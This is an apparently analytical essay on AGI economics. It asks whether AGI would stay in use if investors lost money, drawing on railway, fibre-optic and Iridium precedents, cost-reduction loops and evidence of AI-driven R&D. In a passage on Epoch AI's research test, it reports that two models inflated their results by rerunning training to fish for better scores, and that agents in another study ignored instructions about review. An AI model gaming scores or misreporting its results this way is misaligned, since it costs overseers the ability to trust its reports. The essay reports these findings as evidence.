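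Whether AI companies can earn back their spending also depends on the size of the market. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year, of which $600 billion is only 1.2%. But a developer usually can't charge as much as a person would for the same work. If AI cost a tenth as much, developers would earn $600 billion by doing work that people would charge $6 trillion for, or 12% of world pay. At 3% of the human cost, the ratio found for software tasks, that rises to $20 trillion, or 40% of world pay.

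Cheap AI is therefore good for users but makes it harder for developers to earn back their spending. Developers can still reach these sums if low prices create new demand. For example, a firm that would never have hired anyone to write market reports might pay for a thousand a year at $10 each. The less AI costs compared with people, the more developers depend on this kind of new work to recover their spending.

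Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November need the company to grow even more than the data centre owners need it to. A 10% yearly return on $1.5 trillion is $150 billion, about 15 times Anthropic's adjusted operating profit at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic might earn that much only if its models do a substantial share of the world's work.

### Who keeps the gains

If AI companies compete prices down to the cost of running their models, as *The AGI Windfall Mirage* predicts, most of the gains will go to users. The most direct evidence for this comes from open-weight models. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. By October 2026, open-weight models supplied about 70% of the tokens customers paid for on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, up from 32% in January.

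Nicolas nevertheless thinks the leading developers can keep making money if they keep releasing better models, even without a lasting advantage in any one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI release a leading model about every eight weeks, and open-weight models take about twice that long to catch up. On OpenRouter in October, closed models took 72% of the money even though they cost about six times as much as open-weight ones ($0.52 per million tokens, compared with $0.084). Analysts put Anthropic's gross margin at 65% to 85%, which is more than a seller of a true commodity could earn. The estimate depends on how they treat payments to cloud partners and the cost of serving free users.

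These figures show that customers pay more for the best models, but they are less reassuring about the future. Nicolas emphasises that closed models cost 4.3 times as much as open-weight ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October. However, the difference fell from 93 cents per million tokens to 44 cents, so closed-model developers had to sell more than twice as many tokens to earn the same premium in dollars. They also compete with each other. Anthropic said that discounts and price cuts on new models reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, and OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively.

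Gross margin also leaves out most of the cost of developing new models to stay ahead of competitors. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a new model and earns $300 million a month from it, after running costs, until a cheap rival catches up. The developer makes a $200 million profit if its lead lasts four months, but loses $100 million if it lasts three. If the next model costs $2 billion, the developer needs either a longer lead or a much larger market.

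AGI could make a developer's lead over its rivals less valuable, or it could extend that lead. Once a cheap system can prepare a tax return correctly, an accounting firm has little reason to pay more for a cleverer one. Developers could then charge a premium only for work where better answers keep being worth more, such as drug discovery or chip design. But an AGI that speeds up research could also extend the leading developer's lead by helping it build its next model sooner. Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI having dramatically accelerated progress. Rivals may get a similar boost from their own models, in which case nobody's lead would grow.

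The gains may also go to suppliers. While chips and electricity are scarce, even a developer with eager customers may have to pay much of its margin to cloud companies and chipmakers. Anthropic's operating loss is a small example, as the largest factor the company cited was expensive short-term computing. Meta has the same difficulty with its AI system Muse, which it told investors is very expensive to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this will make it profitable once it has enough revenue. That depends on Meta keeping the savings, which it couldn't do if competitors made the same savings and lowered their prices.

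### How much investment full automation would justify

Current spending on AI looks large compared with AI revenue, but small compared with what AI would be worth if it could do all human work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses an economic model to explore how much investment that prospect would justify. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which allow AI to do a growing share of tasks. This raises economic output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The model calculates the path of investment that gives people the most consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

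Potlogea and Ho report that, with GATE's default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The nine cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 is under 1% of world output. Most of the investment in GATE comes before AI produces much, because the eventual gains are so large. In a simplified example, if full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn, bringing it forward by one year would be worth up to $50 trillion, and a 10% chance of doing so would be worth up to $5 trillion.

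Potlogea and Ho then made the model more cautious. They assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, and that there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. Optimal investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still more than ten times what companies are spending. They take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but say they can't fully explain why companies spend so much less than the model recommends. Possible reasons include future regulation or taxes, the cost of robots, and errors in the model that investors have noticed.

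Epoch AI warns against taking GATE's numbers literally, with good reason. The model assumes that enough computing and research will eventually automate any task, and that software can replace people without robots or other equipment. Its default settings also produced world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely.

A more important limit for investors is that GATE counts all the benefits of an investment, whoever receives them. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who invests on behalf of everyone, which Epoch AI chose to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition between AI companies. An investment can therefore be worthwhile in GATE even if users get nearly all the gains and the people who financed it lose their money.

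By the required-revenue formula, with the same depreciation and margin as before, AI companies would need $15 trillion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return on $25 trillion. That equals 30% of everything the world's workers earn. Full automation might create several times that much value. But if competition between AGIs pushed prices down to a few percent of human wages, the companies would bring in only one or two trillion dollars a year even if they did all the world's work, unless cheap AI led people to buy far more work than they do now.

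## If investors lost their money, would AGI still be used?

AGI would probably still be used, as long as customers paid more than it cost to run. A finished model or data centre is just as useful after its owner goes bankrupt, and the next owner can set prices without regard to what the first one spent. AGI probably wouldn't be used if it cost more to run than its work was worth, or if the money ran out before anyone had built it.

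### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can get back. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre for AGI. Running it costs $1 billion a year, and customers pay $2 billion a year. Over five years the company would make $5 billion after running costs, half of what it borrowed, so it goes bankrupt. But closing the data centre would only add to the loss. If the lenders sell it for $3 billion, the buyer makes a $2 billion profit over the same five years, and customers may see no change except the name of the company that bills them.

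Keeping a data centre open takes much less revenue than building one. If R is yearly revenue, O the yearly running cost and K(r + d) the yearly cost of capital, as in the required-revenue formula, then

keep running if R > O

build or replace if R > O + K(r + d)

With a 10% return and 20% depreciation, the data centre in the example must earn $1 billion a year to stay open, but $4 billion a year before anyone would build another. Premise 5 of the showcase argument, that AGI would not come into wide use if investors got no return, does not distinguish between these two conditions.

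### British railways

British investors put about £44 million into railways in 1847, when the national budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that they implicitly expected the railways to bring in £60 million a year by about 1850. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that originally cost £50, rose to £120, and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849.

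The railways kept growing anyway, as Odlyzko's figures show. The last column is calculated from them.

| Year | Miles open | Capital invested | Yearly revenue | Revenue as share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5 million | £6.1 million | 6.9% |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8 million | £12.7 million | 5.2% |
| 1855 | 8,280 | £297.6 million | £20.5 million | 6.9% |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1 million | £26.4 million | 7.6% |

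Revenue in 1850 was about 5% of the capital invested, and shareholders earned less than that after the cost of coal, staff and repairs. Yet the network nearly tripled in length during the five years when they were losing their money.

Odlyzko explains that companies had spent so much on half-built lines that finishing them for a small return was better than abandoning them for nothing. A line that costs £1 million and earns £40,000 a year after running costs returns 4%, which nobody would have chosen at the start. But once the company has spent £700,000, spending the remaining £300,000 returns 13% a year. Owners of half-built data centres would face the same choice. Lines that companies hadn't started were easier to give up. Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847, and only about 4,500 miles opened between 1845 and 1850.

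### Optical fibre

In the internet boom of the late 1990s, telecoms companies built far more network than anyone needed. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that they had spent $35 billion laying 100 million miles of fibre around the world in two years, and that only 5% of it was in use. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the capacity of long-distance networks grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold.

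Prices collapsed. According to Light Reading, the price of a year's lease on a standard line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in early 2000 to $200,000 about two years later. More than 60 telecoms companies went bankrupt. But people kept using the networks, and Odlyzko notes that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising.

Fibre is a weaker precedent than railways for the idea that somebody will eventually use whatever investors build. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* reports that wireless companies and others were buying unused fibre by 2013, when 27% of the wholesale buyers in one survey had bought some. Low prices kept the fibre available, but demand lagged, and much of it was still unused more than a decade after the crash.

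### Iridium

Iridium is a network of 66 satellites that lets people make phone calls from anywhere on Earth. Motorola led the project, which cost $5 billion. When the service opened in 1998, the phone cost $3,000 and calls cost $6 to $30 a minute, and most business travellers could already use ordinary mobile phones. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*, Iridium spent another $1 billion on operations in its first year and was bankrupt by August 1999. Investors bought it in late 2000 for $25 million.

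Bankruptcy alone would not have saved Iridium. It no longer had to pay interest on its debts, which cut its costs by 40%, but the network was still too expensive to run, and Motorola had uploaded the software to bring the satellites down. The buyers replaced Motorola, which charged $45 million a month to operate the satellites, with Boeing, which charged $3.5 million. They rehired 200 of the 600 employees who had lost their jobs and reopened one of the 18 commercial ground stations. Total costs fell to 8% of the old level, and Iridium needed 60,000 customers to break even, down from a million.

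The US Defense Department also promised the buyers $36 million a year, which nearly covered Boeing's $42 million. TerraDaily (2000) reported that the contract gave 20,000 government users unlimited airtime, which works out to $1,800 a year each. Iridium later earned enough to replace its satellites for about $3 billion. It had 2.54 million subscribers in the third quarter of 2025, according to GovConWire. By July 2026, the rocket company Rocket Lab was buying it, according to *Iridium Reports 4% Revenue Growth in Q2 Amid Rocket Lab Acquisition Deal* (Jewett, 2026).

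### If AGI costs less to run than its work is worth

An AGI that earned more than its running costs would stay in use under new owners, as the railways did. Lenders have already prepared for a borrower's default. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to Elon Musk's company xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders can take over its cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis and rent it to other AI companies until they recover what they lent.

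The first test may involve neoclouds, young companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Investors sold neocloud shares in October 2026 despite strong demand for chips, according to クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026), which also cites a forecast that more than 80% of these companies will struggle to stay independent. In Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (2026), one expert expects new owners and new prices if a neocloud fails, because "the assets don't go away". Another expert warns that customers forced to leave would find it very difficult to get chips elsewhere. That shortage would make a disorderly failure more painful for users, but it also means that somebody would want the failed company's chips.

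AI hardware has a much shorter life than a railway embankment. McNulty puts the failure rate of data centre chips at about 9% a year, based on a 54-day training run at Meta. At that rate, 62% would still work after five years if nobody replaced any. The true figure could be higher, since technicians can presumably repair some of the failed chips. McNulty also worries that a cluster loses much of its value if the staff who know its faults leave. That is a risk for lenders, but a buyer can hire the staff back, as Iridium's buyer did.

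A new owner would eventually have to buy new chips, and revenue would then have to cover their cost. In the opening example, revenue of $2 billion a year is too little to justify another $10 billion data centre. But if chips kept improving about 1.4-fold a year, the estimate cited earlier, equipment with the same output would cost about $1.9 billion five years later. Revenue of less than $1.6 billion a year would then cover both the replacement and the running costs, assuming customers still paid as much for the same work. If they paid too little, owners would let some chips wear out without replacing them, and rents would rise as the supply shrank. Use would fall until the remaining work was worth the full cost of new chips. That could be much less use than before the crash, but it is unlikely to be zero.

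Models need to be updated too, but updating one costs less than building one from scratch, and an AGI could presumably learn much of what was new by reading about it.

### If AGI costs more to run than its work is worth

Here the showcase argument is right, at least for a time. If an hour of AGI's work cost $500 to produce and most customers valued it at $50, cancelling the developer's debts would not help, because every hour sold to them would still lose $450. A new owner would sell AGI to the few customers who would pay more than $500 and use the rest of the chips for cheaper models, so the data centre could be fully used even though AGI was hardly used.

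This need not be permanent. Storing a model costs almost nothing, so an owner could put an AGI aside and bring it back once running costs had fallen. By contrast, if Motorola had brought Iridium's satellites down, reviving the network would have meant building new ones. But a crash could slow the fall in costs, because chipmakers and AI developers would have less to spend on research. That would lengthen the delay, but AGI would stay a showcase permanently only if running costs stopped falling while they were still higher than the value of its work.

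### If the money runs out before AGI

Investors could also give up while AGI is still in development. There would then be no AGI to use at any price, and the crash would delay its arrival.

*Finance and AI timelines*, an April 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that the need for profit would slow AI development. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, about four times as much as Anthropic. There was no obvious reason to think OpenAI was four times as likely to reach AGI, but its consumer product was far better known. The essay inferred that investors were mostly betting on the next Google or Facebook and would eventually insist on profits, especially in a recession. It predicted that within 12 to 18 months, companies would respond by moving people and money from research to products such as customer service agents.

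Selling AI can slow research in another way, because chips that serve customers aren't available for experiments. A developer that gets those chips from cloud companies, and the money for them from investors, also has to consider what both want.

Commenters on the essay raised several objections. One thought that OpenAI's investors had little desire to restrain Sam Altman, who had already defeated the company's board. Another pointed out that Google had reached a leading position in AI while making large profits from other products. If venture capital ran out, Microsoft and Amazon could support OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American and Chinese governments might pay to avoid losing to each other.

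The essay's 12-to-18-month period ended in October 2026, and investors had not forced the choice it described. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 forum post, notes that this revenue tripled in one quarter that year. Growth had slowed by the autumn, but was still at an annual rate of almost fivefold. The essay was right that AI companies would need products that made money, but this did not pull them as far from research as it predicted. Agents that write software sell well, and AI companies can use the same agents to build their next models.

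Lack of financing could still slow AGI's use. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, quotes Musk's claim in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk's own company SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, helped by its income from rockets and satellite internet. Musk gains if competitors look like bad risks, so his claim is weak evidence of how bad conditions were. But it is consistent with the objection that big companies with other businesses would carry on. Even their funds are limited, though, since the largest cloud companies are running short of free cash.

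### How long the delay might be

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much less computing power would delay AI. In their model, the growth rate of agents' time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of the computing power developers use for research and training:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

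If computing power grew at half its past rate, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months. Better algorithms wouldn't make up the difference, because the model assumes that finding them also depends on computing power for experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, which implied slower growth from about 2028. They projected that agents with an even chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay was seven years for agents with 80% reliability. A funding crash would presumably cause a longer delay than a planned slowdown.

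The model's dates already look too late. The best agents' horizons had reached about 16 hours by May 2026, and at the recent pace of tenfold a year they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in 2027. If AGI arrives sooner, there is less time for the money to run out first. The model also rules out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through better software, without more chips. If that happened, a shortage of money would matter much less.

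Construction time also limits computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that developers could once rent the chips they needed almost immediately, but now need new data centres and chip factories that take years to build. Growth in computing power could therefore slow even if investors kept providing money. Long construction times also soften a crash, because companies would probably finish many half-built data centres, as the railway companies finished their lines.

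### Would governments pay?

A government might fund AGI for security or prestige even if it would never make a profit, as the United States did with the Apollo program. It could do so without taking over a company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists share purchases, subsidies, tax breaks and restrictions on competitors among the options. But according to his paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), no national government was publicly known to be running a leading AGI project of its own at the time.

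*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise by the think tank RAND that tested how officials might react. Participants, who advised the US president, first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI, and asked for direct government support. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Their enthusiasm depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The exercise suggests that officials would consider AGI's value to the country as well as its profits, but the events were invented, so it can't show that Congress would approve the money.

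Public funding on the scale of the Apollo programme would replace only part of what private companies spend. Apollo's share of the economy would be about $100 billion a year today, roughly a seventh of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. That is close to the $105 billion a year that Anthropic has committed to spend through 2030, so a programme of that size could fund about one leading developer.

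Governments can also influence AI companies without paying them. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* includes a headline about Pentagon official Emil Michael vowing export controls if AI companies don't cooperate with the government. A government that can get access to the best models through regulation has less reason to finance their developers, at least until one is about to fail.

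Security funding might produce the showcase that the argument predicts, because an intelligence agency could use an AGI that cost $500 an hour and forbid its sale to anyone else. Iridium is a more encouraging precedent. The Defense Department bought a service that stayed open to other customers, and the department's payments kept the network running until more customers signed up.

### Models that anyone can run

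If a developer had published its AGI as an open-weight model, anyone with enough chips could still run it after the developer went bankrupt. Even if the first AGI were closed, an open one would follow within months if the best open models stayed as close behind the best closed ones as they are now.

A crash could widen the gap, though. Developers of open-weight models also need money for training, and some of them train on the answers of closed models, which is called distillation, so they would have less to copy if the leading companies cut back. Open weights don't make a model cheaper to run, either. If an open AGI needed $500 of computing an hour, most people couldn't afford to use it even though it was free to download.

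## Would an AGI that cost more than a person still be worth running?

An AGI that cost more than a person would still be worth running for some work. The break-even condition compares the cost of AI with the cost of a person doing the same task, but sometimes nobody can do the task, or do it in time. A customer would then pay up to what the result is worth, which can be far more than a wage. An expensive AGI might also find ways to make itself cheaper, and its owners would have good reason to try because the market for intellectual work is so large.

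### Work worth more than a wage

Customers might pay extra for speed. MirrorCode, a test from METR and Epoch AI, measures how well AI systems complete very long programming tasks. Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter Import AI that Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 on a task that METR and Epoch AI think would take a person two to 17 weeks to finish. At $120 an hour, the person would cost $9,600 to about $82,000.

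Suppose the AI had cost 100 times as much, $25,100, and a person could do the job in two weeks for $9,600. A firm with time to spare would hire the person. But if the firm lost $10,000 a day until the software was ready, it would lose $140,000 while the person worked and about $6,000 while the AI did. Using the AI would save the firm nearly $119,000, even at the higher price. Emergencies like this are a small part of most firms' work, though, and a firm can sometimes meet a deadline by hiring several people.

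Longer tasks might also justify higher prices. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion of Ord's essays on AI costs, a commenter doubted that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, and asked whether anyone had evidence of how a model's value changes with its abilities. If it is worth more than twice as much, agents' costs could grow faster than their time horizons without making them worse value for money. Replying to someone else, Ord expected heavier use of inference computing to limit both developers' capacity to serve models and people's ability to afford them.

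The commenter has a point, because dividing up work costs money. A person might charge $1,920 for a 16-hour software job. If an agent can manage only eight hours at a time, somebody has to split the job and join the halves, which might take three hours and cost $360. The two halves therefore save the firm $1,560 before it pays for the agent, or $780 each. An agent that can do the whole job saves $1,920, about two and a half times as much as one half. But it can't save the firm more than $1,920, because a person would do the job for that price. Paying an agent more than the human cost of a longer task is justified only if no person or team could do it.

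### The mathematics results of 2026

AI has done work that people had tried and failed to do. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

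An unreleased OpenAI model tackled about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If every attempt took three hours, they took 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours per group of results. Even if an hour of computing cost $100, a group would cost $3,200, less than a month's pay for most professional mathematicians. That excludes the cost of training the model and checking its work, and OpenAI warned that some results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors.

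The results are therefore good evidence that AI can do work no person has done, but they don't show that customers would pay a high price for it. The running cost was low, and OpenAI gave the manuscripts away. It could hardly have charged much for them, because patent law in most countries doesn't cover theorems and anyone who reads a proof can use it.

Many results that are produced once and used everywhere are worth more to society than their producer can collect. Suppose a new algorithm would save 10,000 firms $100 each, or $1 million in total. Spending $100,000 to have an AGI find it would benefit society, but if the AGI's owner can collect only 5% of the savings, the owner receives $50,000 and loses money. The owner could collect far more from a drug, which it can patent, or from a manufacturing process, which it can keep secret. Even then, competition can hold prices down. In *Are the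 last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects that where the price of AI differs from its value, the price will usually be lower because of competition from open-source models.

Discoveries in cryptography would be even harder to sell. If an AGI found a flaw in the encryption that banks use, banks would gain enormously from replacing the encryption before criminals learned of the flaw. But the AGI's owner couldn't describe the flaw to potential buyers without giving much of it away, and demanding money to keep quiet would be extortion. A government might pay, to protect its own systems or to spy on others, and would probably care little about the AGI's cost per hour. Cryptography could therefore support a very expensive AGI, but with only a handful of customers.

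### How AGI could lower its own cost

A company that owns an AGI can profit from its discoveries by using them itself. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion, nearly all for computing, in the 12 months after September 2026. A change that let it do the same work with 1% less computing would be worth about $700 million a year. At $500 an hour, that would pay for 1.4 million hours of the AGI's work, about as many hours as 700 people work in a year. If human researchers could find the same saving for $150 an hour, Anthropic would hire them instead. The AGI would be worth its price only for improvements that people would miss or would find much later.

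The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Costs could fall through a similar loop, since a cheaper AGI would let the same budget pay for more research into reducing its cost further.

Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly further savings become harder to find. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on AGI researchers that cost $1 million a year each, and halving their cost takes 100 researcher-years. The first halving takes one year, after which the same budget pays for 200 researchers. If the next halving takes 150 researcher-years, the company finishes it in nine months and the loop speeds up. If it takes 300, the company needs 18 months and the loop slows down. The example leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which doesn't get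 cheaper just because the researchers do.

An AGI that cost more than a person would start this loop slowly, because each research dollar would buy little of its time. But cheaper AI systems are already doing this kind of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a large model, Sol, carrying out post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from huge amounts of data, on a small model, Luna. Luna matched an o3 model's science score at about 1/725 of the cost, though much of that saving presumably came from Luna's small size rather than Sol's post-training.

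AI systems have also improved the software that trains and runs models. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training roughly 11% faster. Another system wrote a new version of a chip program used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-shape predictor, and it outperformed the best human version by more than 15%. If a step uses a fifth of a model's computing, cutting that step's computing by 15% lowers the total by 3%. Such savings are modest, but they add up and apply to every copy of the model.

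### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. The estimate, which Anthropic published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The rapid rise is more informative than the exact percentage, which depends on what counts as leading.

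Better evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

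METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration of AI R&D over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

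METR measured how fast models were becoming more capable, and costs may not follow the same trend. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut prices 3.2-fold a year. If costs did follow the trend, progress at twice the pace would make that about tenfold. With chips improving as before, an AGI that started at a thousand times the cost of a person would then match that cost in 2.6 years instead of 4.6.

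Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the increase in productivity. One reason, given in a forum discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, is that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double the useful output.

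AI is also getting better at some work other than coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult points in real research where someone had to choose what to try next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Epoch AI's test of original research

AI has done much worse when it has had to invent a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The paper compares the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

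Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Under a more generous assessment, it achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Epoch AI's researchers had to check everything. Even if an AGI cost nothing to run, it would be expensive to use for research if it did the same, because researchers would have to check its work.

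Epoch AI then tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human method. Neither model matched it, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out an idea rather than having one. An earlier study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found a similar difficulty when agents worked on the same questions as unpublished human projects. The agents did all the engineering, but they ignored instructions about how long to explore and how often to get their work reviewed. The original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers.

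Epoch AI's test is harsher than it looks, because it compares AI with a human project that succeeded. Many research teams with the same budget would also have found nothing worth publishing. The test covers only one invention, so the 15% figure doesn't mean Sol is 15% as good as a researcher.

The findings from Anthropic and Epoch AI are compatible. AI can lead a quarter of a company's research work and still be bad at original ideas, because most research work consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. Lowering a model's cost involves much of the same work. If the first AGI were expensive because its software was inefficient, AI could probably bring the cost down quickly. If lowering the cost required a new kind of algorithm, today's systems would help less, although an AGI should by definition be able to do research that they can't.

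### The size of the labour market

Workers earn about half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, but developers can compete for that money only if AGI costs less than the workers do. The size of the labour market is mainly a reason to keep funding AGI until it gets cheaper. A developer that expected to collect even 1% of world pay, or $500 billion a year, could justify spending a great deal on lowering AGI's running costs.

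Economists reply that the wage bill overstates AGI's value, because intellectual work is often worth little without other scarce resources. Suppose a drug company employs 50 people to design drugs and 50 to test them, and each group can handle ten drugs a year. AGI takes over the design work and produces 1,000 designs. If all the designers retrain as testers, the company can test 20 drugs a year, so its output only doubles. If it can't find more patients for its trials, output stays at ten, and the company saves only the designers' pay. In both cases, it would pay for more designs only if they were better than the ones it already had.

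Models of economic growth differ on how much such limits matter. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), people often argue that AI that matches human abilities could raise world growth above 30% a year, because owners can use what AI earns to make more AI. If a copy of AGI costs $1 million to set up and earns $300,000 a year after running costs, reinvesting all of its earnings makes the number of copies grow 30% a year. Epoch AI also cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks.

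Other models predict much less growth. In the late 2010s, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth can stay modest even when machines do most tasks, because it is limited by essential tasks that are hard to improve. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. He was modelling AI that could profitably do only a small share of tasks, so his estimate isn't a forecast for AGI.

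The two sides differ mainly over what happens as AGI becomes plentiful. If the copies have too few laboratories, factories or patients to work with, earnings per copy might fall from $300,000 to $50,000, and reinvestment would produce growth of 5% instead of 30%. If a copy earned less than it cost to run, nobody would make more copies. In these models, explosive growth happens only if AGI is already profitable, so it can't make an unprofitable AGI worth running.

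Bottlenecks are a smaller problem for an expensive AGI than for a cheap one, because its owners would run only a few copies and give them the most valuable work, such as the drug company's first ten extra designs. Scarce complements limit the gain from those ten designs far less than the gain from the thousandth.

### How large the niche could be

Demand for today's most expensive models suggests that the market for a costly AGI could be small. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, summarises an August Financial Times report that customers were favouring cheaper tools, although Anthropic told investors it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year.

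Suppose each of those 6,000 customers spent $1 million a year on an AGI that cost $500 an hour. The developer would have $6 billion of revenue, about 9% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. The customers would get 12 million hours of work, about as much as 6,000 full-time employees do in a year. Under the required-revenue formula and the earlier starting assumptions, that revenue would support about $10 billion of data centres. The cloud companies are spending close to a hundred times that amount in a single year.

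These figures are guesses. A drug company might spend far more than $1 million if AGI could do something its own scientists couldn't, while a law firm might buy none. If AGI cost $50 an hour, the same $6 billion would buy ten times as much work, and many more firms would be interested.

Almost nobody would use an AGI that did the work of 6,000 people, and most tasks would still be cheaper to give to a person or a simpler AI system. But the AGI could still affect millions of people who never paid for an hour of its time. They might take a drug that it designed, or use ordinary AI that it had made cheaper.

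Profits from a niche could also fund its expansion. By spending a tenth of its $6 billion, the developer could put $600 million a year into research on lowering running costs without raising more from investors. But profits aren't always used this way. Concorde's airlines also covered their operating costs, and nobody used the money to develop a cheaper version of the plane.
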